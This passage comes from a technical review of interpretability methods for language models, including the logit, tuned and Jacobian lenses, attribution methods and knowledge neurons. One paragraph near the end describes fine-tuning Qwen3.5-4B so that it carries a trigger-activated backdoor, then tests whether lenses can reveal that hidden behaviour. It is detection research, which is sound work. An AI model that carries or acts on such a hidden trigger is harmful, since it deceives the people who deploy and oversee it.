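They sorted each model's vocabulary by how often the tokens occur in the English Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of the text, and tokens outside the top thousand make up 35% to 40%. They then gave the models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded the token ranked most likely at every layer.

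At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Tokens outside the thousand most frequent made up only about 10% of the top-ranked tokens in the early layers and roughly four times that share at the end. The trend was similar in the other models.

Gupta and colleagues also counted how often the final output differed from an early layer's top prediction. In Pythia-6.9B, this happened to almost 80% of first-layer predictions from the top ten tokens and to nearly all of those from outside the top thousand. Across models, they put the share of early predictions that later change at 60% to 80% in one passage and at more than 80% in another. They argue that a common word is the safest prediction in the first layers because attention has brought in little context and the model hasn't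 yet reached the facts stored in its middle layers.

The logit lens shows the opposite pattern. In the early layers, most of its top tokens are not among the thousand most frequent. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens's failure to decode early layers. If the readings are close to random, rare tokens will dominate, because 98% of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary fall outside the thousand most frequent.

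### Does the lens create the pattern?

The tuned lens itself could also be producing the frequent words. Its training loss gives more weight to common tokens, so the map might learn to handle only those. Gupta and colleagues give one general argument against this explanation and report two tests of it.

Frequent tokens dominate only in the early layers, which suggests that the loss alone does not produce them. Each layer's map is trained separately with the same loss, so if the loss were the only cause, frequent tokens should dominate at every layer.

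The first test compared each token's average probability at each layer with its average in the final output. The tuned lens matched the final averages closely in Pythia-6.9B, while the logit lens gave frequent tokens far too little probability in the early layers. So the tuned lens doesn't assign extra probability to frequent tokens.

For the second test, they trained new lenses and reduced the contribution of "the" to the loss by a factor of 1,000, so that it affected training about as much as a much rarer token would. In Pythia-6.9B, "the" was still the second most common top token in the early layers.

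The second test makes it unlikely that the weighting of the loss explains the result, at least for this token. The averages in the first test are weaker evidence. Suppose that "the" is the most common token in a text and makes up 5% of it. A lens with no information about the context would do best to give "the" a probability of 5% at every position. Its average probability for "the" would then be exactly right, even though "the" would be its top token every time.

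The lens may therefore default to frequent words when a hidden state contains little that an affine map can use. That would explain why these words become less common among its predictions in higher layers. It would also explain the high rate of revision, since a constant prediction of "the" is wrong wherever the final output is something else. This objection does not undermine Gupta and colleagues' narrower conclusion that the readings reflect how much information the early layers hold. Their description of models as "early statistical guessers" goes further, because it treats the common words as proposals that the model makes and later revises. To support it, they would have to show that later layers use these proposals.

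### Easy and hard predictions

Gupta and colleagues also used the tuned lens to compare the layers at which different predictions appear. On multiple-choice questions, the valid options became the top-ranked predictions within the first half of the layers, and their order changed in the second half. In Pythia-6.9B, the middle layers favoured option A. When the task was to label a review, "positive" stayed ahead of "negative" on average until the last layer.

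They checked this with activation patching, which doesn't use the lens. They saved the hidden state from which the model was about to answer a sentiment question and put it into the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. When they did this in the early layers, the model still answered with a letter, but from a certain layer on, it answered "positive" or "negative". In three of the four models, this change came at about the layer where the lens first showed only valid options at the top. The exception was Llama3-8B, where the invalid option "neutral" and lower-case versions of the letters stayed near the top for longer.

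This is the paper's strongest evidence that a tuned-lens reading can correspond to something the model uses, but it concerns the set of possible answers, not the common words in the first layers.

For factual questions that the models answered correctly, Gupta and colleagues found that one-token answers appeared at around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers. When the answer was longer, its first token appeared at around layer 25 in both models, and later tokens appeared at earlier layers. In Pythia-6.9B, the tokens of three-token answers appeared on average at about layers 27, 20 and 12. Later tokens are easier to predict because the input already contains the beginning of the answer. For example, "City" is an obvious continuation of "New York". When the models answered incorrectly, multi-token answers did not need more layers than one-token answers.

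In ordinary text, determiners such as "the" first reached the top at around layer 5, and nouns, verbs and adjectives nearer layer 20. This resembles the order claim, but it concerns the word the model is about to produce, not the analysis of words it has read. It also results partly from the frequency pattern, because a lens that ranks "the" first by default will be right early whenever the final output is "the". To reduce this problem, Gupta and colleagues also recorded when a token entered the top ranks and stayed there, and found a similar order.

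### How the readout changes the layer

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, compared the two lenses on one 12-layer model with 125 million parameters, trained to make its units easier to interpret. In the middle layers, decoding accuracy was about 0.05 to 0.08 with the logit lens and 0.30 to 0.36 with the tuned lens.

Oskin also applied both lenses to what each layer (numbered 0 to 11) adds as the model completes "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". With the logit lens, words related to the answer appeared only in layers 9 to 11. With the tuned lens, they appeared six layers earlier, in layer 3, where the feed-forward part already promoted "worst". In layer 5, the feed-forward part gave "opposite", and the attention part gave "ever", "imaginable" and "possible", which fit a superlative.

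"Opposite" is relevant to the dispute about skipping ahead because it looks like an intermediate step rather than the answer. The "worst" at layer 3 could be an example of skipping, but it became the top prediction only in the last layers.

For "worst" and "opposite", Oskin applied both lenses at the last position of the prompt, so the six-layer difference comes from the lens. The superlative words come from an earlier position, at "of", where Oskin gives no logit-lens reading. The comparison uses only one prompt and one training run.

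The logit lens connected 38.7% of this model's feed-forward units to a nameable category of words. When Oskin counted a unit as readable if either the logit lens or the tuned lens could decode it, the share rose to 65.3%, though part of that rise may come from giving each unit two chances. Neither lens could decode the remaining units, about 35% of the total.

The choice of lens can reverse a conclusion. Belrose and colleagues defined the prediction depth of an example as the layer after which its top token stops changing. They checked whether examples with greater depth had taken Pythia 12B longer to learn during training. On QQP, a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, the rank correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. Examples that took longer to learn therefore tended to settle at later layers under the tuned lens but at earlier layers under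 the logit lens.

A statement such as "the fact appears at layer 20" therefore needs to specify the readout, the position, and how high the token must rank to count. Without these details, it can't establish where the model retrieved the fact, which is what the transport claim is about. Comparisons that use the same readout throughout may be more robust. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can help explain closed ones, replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens on 100 test prompts and found no sign that the choice significantly affected its results. This check was exploratory and used one random seed and only some of the layers.

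## Reading a layer by its average effect on the output

The Jacobian lens measures how the output changes when a hidden state changes slightly, whereas the tuned lens learns which hidden states tend to come before which outputs. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) and applied it mainly to the company's chat model Claude Sonnet 4.5. It recovers intermediate steps that the model never writes out, so it bears more directly on the transport claim than the older lenses do. But its readings describe a hidden state's average effect over many texts, which can differ from the effect in the text at hand.

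### From a small change to a list of words

Suppose we raise one number in a hidden state by a tiny amount and run the remaining layers. The final hidden state at that position will shift, and those at later positions may also shift through attention. Dividing the shift in one number of a final hidden state by the original change gives a derivative. If a hidden state has 4,000 numbers, each pair of positions has 4,000 × 4,000 derivatives, which form a Jacobian matrix.

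This matrix differs from text to text, because later layers respond differently in different contexts. Gurnee and colleagues average it over a thousand texts of 128 tokens each, over the positions $i$ in them, and over every position $j$ from $i$ onward:

$$J_l[a,b] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\; i,\; j \ge i}\left[\frac{\partial h_j^{L}[b]}{\partial h_i^{l}[a]}\right]$$

The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the average rise in number $b$ of the final hidden state per unit of rise in number $a$ at layer $l$. To read a hidden state, they multiply it by this matrix, rescale the result and apply the unembedding:

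$$q^l = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\mathrm{Norm}(h^l J_l)\, W_U\right)$$

(For Sonnet 4.5 they took the derivatives of the second-to-last layer instead of the last, because including the last one sometimes added noise to the readings.)

The logit lens is the case in which $J_l$ is the identity matrix $I$, which leaves every vector unchanged. At a single position, the final hidden state is $h^L = h^l + R$, where $R$ is everything that the later layers add, so

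$$\frac{\partial h^{L}}{\partial h^{l}} = I + \frac{\partial R}{\partial h^{l}}.$$

The logit lens keeps the first term and drops the second, which describes how later layers respond to the hidden state. The effect on later positions has no identity term, because the residual stream doesn't connect positions and the whole effect passes through attention.

In the two-dimensional example with "Paris" and "Rome", the Jacobian of the upper layers is the quarter turn, so the Jacobian lens reads both cities correctly at the middle layer. But if the quarter turn is the step that looks up the capital, the lens shows "Paris" before that step has happened, just as the tuned lens does.

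Averaging over contexts makes this less likely in a real model. Most texts that mention France don't require the model to name its capital. Suppose later layers turn a "France" component into "Paris" in one context out of ten and pass it on as "France" in the other nine. The averaged matrix then gives "France" a weight of 0.9 and "Paris" 0.1, so the lens shows "France" first, even on a prompt that requires the capital.

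### The case against the tuned lens

Gurnee and colleagues object that the tuned lens relies on correlations. Two features, $x$ and $y$, might always occur together in ordinary text, while later layers use only $y$ to raise the score of "euro". A map that learns to predict the output could then put its weight on $x$ as easily as on $y$, even though the derivative of that score with respect to $x$ is zero.

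The three lenses gave different readings on a prompt that required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but it gave word fragments below layer 58 (Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the depth). The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward.

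They then assembled six sets of prompts, each requiring a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and checked how high each lens ranked that concept. The Jacobian lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two sets, including the one with multi-step factual questions, and large on the other four. The tuned lens came last. This test measures how many of the known concepts a lens finds, but not how often it shows a plausible concept that the model never used.

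The ranking reverses when the lenses are judged by how well they predict the model's next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens is worst through most of the network, behind even the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want to see the computation before the answer. The Jacobian lens's poor predictions also mean that it does more than correct a change of coordinates, since correction alone should bring its readings closer to the output.

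In one of their comparisons, the tuned lens's matrix hardly changes the hidden state in roughly the first third of the layers. Nearly all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens in those layers comes from the constant $b_l$, which is the same for every text. This supports the suspicion that the frequent words Gupta and colleagues saw in early layers are the lens's default output, at least if their smaller models behave like Sonnet 4.5.

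### The layers with informative readings

| Depth in Sonnet 4.5 | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Mostly noise | Mostly noise | Mostly its constant |
| 38–58% | Intermediate concepts | Mostly noise | Likely output |
| 62–92% | Intermediate concepts | Increasingly the same concepts | Likely output |
| Above 92% | Next token | Next token | Next token |

In the middle layers, the top token of the Jacobian lens often stays the same over several neighbouring positions, as we would expect of a topic or an intermediate result. In the last layers, it changes from position to position again. The content therefore doesn't become steadily more abstract from the first layer to the last.

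Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the lowest third of the layers contains nothing the model could put into words, or whether the lens can't read it. To test for a change at the lower boundary without using the lens, they replaced a country name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the hidden state moved from one country to the other roughly in line with the blend. From around layer 38, it stayed near one of the two and switched abruptly at some threshold. This suggests that the model processes the country name differently above the boundary, but the test doesn't settle what the earlier layers contain.

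### Intermediate results and swaps

The clearest sequence of steps came from Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, on the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The model has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. In the first third of the layers, the lens showed none of these numbers. They then rose in the ranking together and separated at around layer 71, where 21 reached the top. 42 followed about eight layers later on the percentage scale, and 49 reached the top only at the end. Activation patching located the steps at the same depths.

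To test whether later layers use such intermediate results, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another. Each token $v$ has a lens vector, $J_l W_U[v]$, which is the direction in the hidden state that raises the token's score. Here $W_U[v]$ is the token's column in the unembedding. If a hidden state contains 5 units of the "spider" vector and 1 unit of the "ant" vector, the swap leaves it with 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant" and changes nothing else.

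On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", making this swap at every position changed the model's top answer from "8" to "6". Across 50 factual prompts with one unspoken step, the swap produced the answer that matched the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer. If the "spider" vector simply contained some of the vector for "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth. Later layers thus seem to receive "spider" from earlier ones and compute the number of legs from it. This is evidence for the dependence claim and, since the model had to retrieve "spider" itself, also for the transport of an intermediate fact.

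Gurnee and colleagues also tested directions they had found without the lens. For each unspoken concept, such as China, they averaged the hidden states over prompts that imply it and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split the resulting vector into two parts: a combination of at most 25 lens vectors, which explained only about 10% to 15% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the remainder did so on 28%. When they swapped the remainder and also held the concept's lens components at their original values, the rate fell to 6%. As with Shen and colleagues' encoding probe, a component's share of the hidden state poorly predicts how much the model uses it.

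A model can use the same representation to answer several questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that swapping the representation of "France" for that of "China" changed the answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". This example was unusually successful. In the systematic test, which used countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps (40%) produced the intended answer. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53%). Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, either because the model handles small numbers along other directions or because it doesn't pass them on in this way.

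### When the average differs from the case at hand

A concept can appear in the readings without contributing to the answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task on passages in Spanish and other languages. On a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language. When it had to name a famous author in that language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when given that task, and it still detected a French sentence in the passage. Across eight passages, the language's name was about equally readable in all four tasks.

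The model can also use information that the lens does not show. When it continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, although the lens showed no numbers and swapping the counts had no effect. When the same model was asked for the length of a line, the lens did show numbers, and swapping the counts changed its answer. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that routine processing bypasses the lens directions while flexible reasoning uses them, and they compare this with a theory of consciousness.

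Whether simple factual recall depends on the lens vectors matters for the transport claim, and the results are mixed. The researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at each position over a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly changed, but on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, the altered Sonnet 4.5 scored well below an intact Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's summary lists "recalling simple facts" among the abilities that don't involve these directions, which fits only the multiple-choice result.

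A layer's effects on the output can also cancel out when averaged over contexts. Imagine that a middle layer stores a number $c$, which is 1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false, in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero. Half of all contexts contain the question "Is this true?" and the other half "Is this false?". Later layers add $c$ to the score for "yes" in the first kind of context and $-c$ in the second, so the average effect is zero.

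| Statement | Question | $c$ | Derivative of the "yes" score | Actual effect on "yes" | Effect according to the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Is this true? | 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| True | Is this false? | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| False | Is this true? | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| False | Is this false? | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The average derivative is ½ × (+1) + ½ × (−1) = 0, so the lens misses a component that the model uses every time. Removing $c$ would change the score in all four rows, and a linear probe could easily read $c$. The tuned lens wouldn't help, because the answer depends on whether the signs of two features match, which is the exclusive-or problem again. A derivative computed for each text separately, as in gradient attribution, would have the right sign in each row.

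If three quarters of the contexts contained the question "Is this true?", the average would be ¾ − ¼ = ½. The lens would show half the real effect in those contexts and the wrong sign in the rest. Likewise, a reading of "Italy" at layer 50 means that such a hidden state tends to make the model output "Italy" at this position or later in ordinary texts. Researchers have to intervene on the specific prompt to find out whether "Italy" contributed to this particular answer.

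### Tests on other models

A reviewer invited by Anthropic worked with two collaborators to refit the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 texts, and they reproduced several of the experiments. On some of their prompts, though, swapping the answer was about as effective as swapping the intermediate concept, which weakens the argument from timing for that model. The reviewer expects the lens to miss some concepts and falsely detect others, and thinks it is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

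The Jacobian lens did much worse in an independent test on GPT-2, which used 60 prompts and measured how highly the lens ranked the token the model was about to produce. In GPT-2 small, it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers compared. In GPT-2 medium, it did better at only one of 23, layer 0, where the two were effectively tied, with a median rank of 220 for the logit lens and 221 for the Jacobian lens. In the early layers of the small model, the Jacobian lens's median rank was in the thousands, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 texts instead of 30 didn't change the outcome. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text, where hidden states are often atypical, lowered its early-layer rank from about 8,300 to 400, still far behind the logit lens.

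This result is unsurprising by itself, since the Jacobian lens was also the worst predictor of the next token in Sonnet 4.5. It is more surprising that the Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting the tokens one to five positions ahead, because its average includes effects on later positions. But neither comparison tested whether it finds intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

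The rank a lens gives the right token can be a misleading score. In the same test, both lenses added the same constant in their last step, and its values correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of each token's frequency. A lens can therefore rank the right token fairly high just by favouring common ones. When the tester kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the Jacobian matrix, the lens appeared to win at 7 of 11 layers, but its top choices over all 60 prompts were just nine different tokens, all fillers such as commas.

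Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, compared the two lenses on Minerva-7B-Instruct, a 32-layer Italian and English model. They made 125 prompts by combining 25 facts with five ways of inserting a falsehood, such as asking about the population of "London, capital of France". The model answered 29 incorrectly. Davide and Collovà counted the truth as present but suppressed if the correct word was among a lens's top ten tokens.

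| Depth | Suppressed prompts found by the Jacobian lens | Found by the logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–35% | 14 | 12 |
| 35–61% | 23 | 20 |
| 61–94% | 25 | 21 |
| 94–100% | 17 | 15 |

The Jacobian lens ranked the correct word in the top ten for more prompts than the logit lens at every depth, but the largest gap, 25 prompts against 21, could be due to chance (p = 0.125). The gap also depends on the cut-off at ten. In the four extra prompts, the Jacobian lens ranked the correct word 8th or 9th, and the logit lens ranked it between 17th and 21st. The study gives no false-alarm rate for either lens. "Paris" could rank high just because the question mentions France, even if the model hasn't represented Paris as the right answer.

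Davide and Collovà also removed the false word's direction from the hidden states at 61% to 94% of the depth. Two human annotators, who didn't know which direction had been removed, judged that this corrected 11 of the 25 answers and that removing a random direction corrected none. The choice of lens made almost no difference here. By an automatic count, the correct word returned in 13 cases with the Jacobian direction and 12 with the logit-lens direction. But in Sonnet 4.5, removing Jacobian directions had about twice the effect of removing logit-lens directions on multi-step questions.

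The depths don't match either. In Minerva, the correct word first reached the top ten at a median of 16% of the depth, well within the layers where the lens gave mostly noise in Sonnet 4.5. The informative band may start lower in Minerva, or the early readings may reflect word associations. Davide and Collovà fitted their lens on 100 texts, a tenth as many as Gurnee and colleagues used, and expect more texts to reduce the noise in the early layers.

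### Changing how the derivatives are computed

These derivatives are computed by working backward from the output, and Gurnee and colleagues tried several variants of this backward pass. One treated the attention weights as fixed, so that a change in the hidden state could alter the information attention moves but not how much weight it gives each position. Others counted only the effect on the same position, or only on later ones. The researchers found the results fairly consistent, with somewhat larger causal effects when attention was fixed. The invited reviewer instead concluded from the same comparison that the same-position version is only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the advantage comes from including later positions.

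*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes and tests a more extensive revision, the J++-lens by Ayonrinde and Lindsey. This lens sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian separately in each. It then adds up the eight matrices, using positive or negative weights chosen so that the lens shows the known intermediate step on a set of practice questions. The backward pass also uses different rules at the rescaling steps and in the feed-forward parts to keep noise from building up.

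The test used versions of Qwen3.5-4B trained to have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The researchers decoded the difference between the weights before and after this training, and checked whether a word for the hidden behaviour ranked near the top. With the J++-lens, such a word ranked in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings, and higher than with the ordinary Jacobian lens in 11 of 12. The ordinary Jacobian lens often improved on the logit lens within single layers, but rarely when the researchers combined all layers, because it ranked the same unrelated tokens highly in many of them. When they decoded differences between hidden states instead of weights, both Jacobian lenses gave mixed results.

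The J++-lens learns from labelled intermediate steps, so it loses one advantage of the original, which has no training target. It has only eight weights per layer, which leaves little capacity to memorise answers. But it doesn't solve the problem of cancelling signs. Even if "Is this true?" and "Is this false?" fell into separate clusters, with averages of +1 and −1, the lens would still combine them into one matrix for all texts. Any weights that make $c$ visible for one question would give it the wrong sign for the other.

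## Attributing an answer to layers, heads and neurons

A readout can show that "Paris" ranks high at some layer, but not which components put it there. Attribution methods divide the answer's score among the layers, attention heads and neurons that produced it. They mostly attribute it to the upper layers, while other methods locate the same kind of fact in lower layers. Much of this disagreement arises because the simplest attribution methods count only the last step in a chain of computation.

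### Splitting the answer's score

Because layers only add to the residual stream, the answer's score is a sum. Direct logit attribution takes its terms one by one, down to single attention heads. (An attention part consists of several heads, and each head has its own weights for where to attend.) If component $c$ adds the vector $c_n$ at the last position $n$, the score of token $v$ is

$$\text{logit}_v = \sum_{c} \frac{c_n \, G \, W_U[v]}{\sigma}$$

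Here $W_U[v]$ is the token's column in the unembedding. The model divides the last hidden state by $\sigma$, the root mean square of its entries, and multiplies each dimension by a learned factor in $G$. Each term of the sum is one component's direct contribution. The logit lens applies the same operation to a whole hidden state instead of a single component's output.

The split is exact only while $\sigma$ stays fixed. Because $\sigma$ depends on the whole hidden state, removing one component changes the scale of all the others. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) keeps $\sigma$ at its value from the model's normal run.

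A component's contribution to one token also means little until we compare it with its contributions to the other tokens. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, give an example with a vocabulary of four tokens, where adding 3 to one token's score and 1 to each of the others has the same effect on the probabilities as adding 6 and 4. McGrath and colleagues therefore subtract the average over the vocabulary, which gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both cases.

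### Feed-forward parts as memories

A feed-forward part can be split further. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write its output as a sum over pairs of keys and values:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The key $k_i$ and the value $v_i$ are fixed vectors of weights, $x$ is the input, and $f$ is a function that sets negative numbers to zero or close to it. Each pair is a neuron, and $f(x \cdot k_i)$ is its activation. In one illustration, a key responds to texts that describe a period of time and end in "a", and the matching value raises the score of "while".

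"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. For ten random neurons per layer, the researchers retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated the neuron most strongly, and graduate students looked for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as a shared last word. In layers 10 to 16, most were semantic, such as a shared topic of TV shows without shared wording. Removing the last word also changed the activation less in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

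This supports the order claim without relying on a probe, because the keys are part of the model's own computation. But it comes from only 160 keys in one small model, and a single person labelled each key.

The values fit this account less easily. Geva and colleagues used the unembedding to convert each value into a ranking of tokens, then compared the top token with the word that followed the text that most strongly activated the corresponding key. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for random guesses. They point out that the lower layers may use different coordinates, which could explain the low match rate there.

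*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) used a less strict test and got a different result. Annotators looked for any common theme among a value's top 30 tokens, and they found themes, mostly semantic, at every layer of the same model and of GPT-2. One value in GPT-2, for example, promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Depending on the layer, 20% to 65% of the top tokens in GPT-2 belonged to a theme, compared with 16% for random vectors. So the division into shallow lower layers and semantic upper layers describes what the neurons respond to, but not what they add to the residual stream.

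The 2020 paper concludes that the model builds its output "in a bottom-up fashion". This means that the model gradually refines a prediction, and the details don't suggest that one memory supplies the answer and later layers pass it on. A typical text activated hundreds of neurons in each layer. The feed-forward part's top token differed from the top token of every one of its neurons in at least 68% of the examples at every layer. When a feed-forward part changed the model's leading token, the new leading token was usually a compromise and only rarely the feed-forward part's own top token.

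Researchers still work with this view. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the memories with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break hidden states into interpretable features, and finds the memories nearly as interpretable.

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for the neurons behind individual facts in the 12-layer BERT. They gave the model prompts like "The capital of Ireland is ___" and measured how the probability $P$ of the right answer depends on a neuron's activation $a$.

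The derivative of $P$ at the neuron's actual activation $\bar a$ can be misleading, because the probability may already have levelled off there. Integrated gradients, an older method that they adapted, averages the derivative along the way from zero to $\bar a$ and multiplies the result by $\bar a$:

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar a \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar a)}{\partial a}\, d\alpha$$

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2, and $P$ rises from 0.2 to 0.8 as the activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The derivative at 2 is zero, while integrated gradients gives 0.6. When only one neuron varies, as in this formula, the integral equals $P(\bar a) - P(0)$, the probability lost by setting the activation to zero. It therefore includes effects that pass through later layers, unlike direct logit attribution.

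For each fact, Dai and colleagues used several differently worded prompts and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of them. This left about four "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the top layers. Setting their activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen by activation alone changed the probability by under 2%. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.2 knowledge neurons on average, and facts with different relations shared almost none.

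Dai and colleagues adjusted their threshold until the average number of neurons per fact lay between two and five, so the low number isn't a finding. The right answer kept about 71% of its probability without these neurons, so much of the recall must depend on other neurons. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites recent evidence of "degenerate" knowledge neurons, different sets of neurons that encode the same fact. Such duplicates would explain why the model can still recall a fact without one set.

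The concentration in the top layers also arises partly because Dai and colleagues scored only neurons at the position of the blank, where BERT has to produce the answer. A neuron at the position of "Ireland" that retrieved something about the country couldn't appear in their results, whatever its layer. They note that their finding agrees with Tenney and colleagues' finding, but Tenney and colleagues studied labels that BERT infers from the sentence, not facts stored in its weights.

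### Direct contributors and the neurons that activate them

Integrated gradients requires many passes through the model, which is expensive for a model like Llama-7B, with about 350,000 feed-forward neurons. Yu and Ananiadou proposed a static score, which takes a single ordinary run. If a neuron adds the vector $v$ to a residual stream $h$, its importance for the correct answer $w$ is

$$\mathrm{Imp}(v) = \log p(w \mid h + v) - \log p(w \mid h)$$

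where $p(w \mid h)$ is the logit lens's probability for $w$.

The tests covered six kinds of knowledge (languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers and months) in GPT2-large and Llama-7B, using questions where the right word was among the model's top ten predictions. In Llama-7B, setting the ten highest-scoring feed-forward neurons to zero for each question reduced the average probability of the right word from 21.5% to 9.2%. Choosing the neurons by any of the seven other static scores produced a smaller drop.

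For all six kinds of knowledge, the ten attention or feed-forward parts that contributed most were in the upper half of the model. None was below layer 16 of 32 in Llama-7B or layer 19 of 36 in GPT2-large (both counted from 0). In Llama-7B, attention neurons contributed more than feed-forward neurons to knowledge of languages and countries, but less to knowledge of colours and numbers. Related kinds of knowledge shared heads. When Yu and Ananiadou switched off the top 1% of heads for one kind of knowledge, the probability of right answers fell by 48% for that kind but by only 9% for unrelated kinds.

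The layers in which the top contributors are found depend partly on how contribution is scored. In Llama-7B, the top feed-forward neurons were spread over layers 17 to 31 when scored by the increase in log probability, but were all in layers 23 to 31 when scored by the plain increase in probability. The logarithm gives more weight to increases that start from a low probability. For example, one neuron might raise the answer's probability from 0.1% to 1%, and another in a higher layer might raise it from 40% to 80%. The higher neuron counts about 44 times as much by plain probability (0.4 against 0.009), but the lower one counts more than three times as much by logarithm (2.3 against 0.69).

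Yu and Ananiadou call these direct contributors "value neurons". They also looked for "query neurons", which help activate the value neurons without necessarily promoting the answer. A value neuron fires when its input matches its key, so they took the dot product of that key with what each earlier neuron added to the input. A large product means the earlier neuron helped the value neuron fire.

This gave Yu and Ananiadou a rough chain in which feed-forward neurons in the lower and middle layers activate attention neurons in the middle to upper layers, which then activate the feed-forward neurons near the top that promote the answer. Switching off 1,000 query neurons in the lower layers for each question cut the probability of the right answer by 95% in both models, while switching off 1,000 random neurons cut it by about 1%. Yet few of the query neurons showed any connection to the answer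 when read with the unembedding.

This supports the dependence claim, since the upper neurons need input from lower ones that don't themselves promote the answer. But random neurons are a weak control, because they may hardly be active on the question. Comparing the effect on related and unrelated knowledge, as was done for attention heads, is a better test of whether the damage is specific.

### Why attribution points to the upper layers

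Suppose layer 10 adds a feature meaning "a Paris landmark" in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero. Layer 25 detects this feature and adds 4 to the score of "Paris". Direct attribution gives layer 10 a contribution of 0 and layer 25 a contribution of 4, but removing either would lower the score by 4. A method that intervenes on hidden states, such as causal tracing, could detect layer 10's effect. The two results are compatible because the intervention identifies where the model retrieves the fact, while direct attribution identifies where it raises the score of the word.

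Position matters as much as layer, because only what components add at the last position enters the final sum. In "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", what the model computes at the words "Eiffel Tower" makes no direct contribution. If the model retrieves the location at those words and an attention head moves it to the last position, direct attribution credits that head.

McGrath and colleagues compared layers' direct contributions to the answer with the effect of removing them, using a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, removing an early layer had a large effect on the answer, although early layers contributed almost nothing directly.

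More recent evidence suggests that models may benefit from keeping intermediate work away from the directions the unembedding uses. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained nine small 12-layer models, five of which were usable. In those five, the attention output was nearly at right angles to the final prediction at every layer (75° to 96°). The feed-forward output stayed near 85° through most of the layers and fell to about 55° only at the top.

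Oskin then rotated the vectors that attention moves between positions by 10° toward the unembedding's directions. This harmed the models' predictions 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When Oskin stopped attention from mixing positions, the two rotations did about equal harm. Oskin's explanation is that attention averages over many positions, which would blur the predictions if it happened along the directions that determine them. A low direct contribution may therefore be part of how attention works rather than a sign that attention does little.

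These models also seem to add the answer late rather than produce it by rotating existing content. In the layers where the answer appeared, the best-fitting rotation accounted for only 38% of the change in the hidden states. This is evidence against the version of the transport claim that says the middle layers already hold the finished answer and the upper layers only change its coordinates, like the quarter turn in the two-dimensional example. The upper layers could still be computing the new material from a fact that lower layers retrieved. The results may not apply to factual recall in larger models, because these models had only 125 million parameters and the texts were general web pages. After all, Yu and Ananiadou found large direct contributions from attention in Llama-7B.

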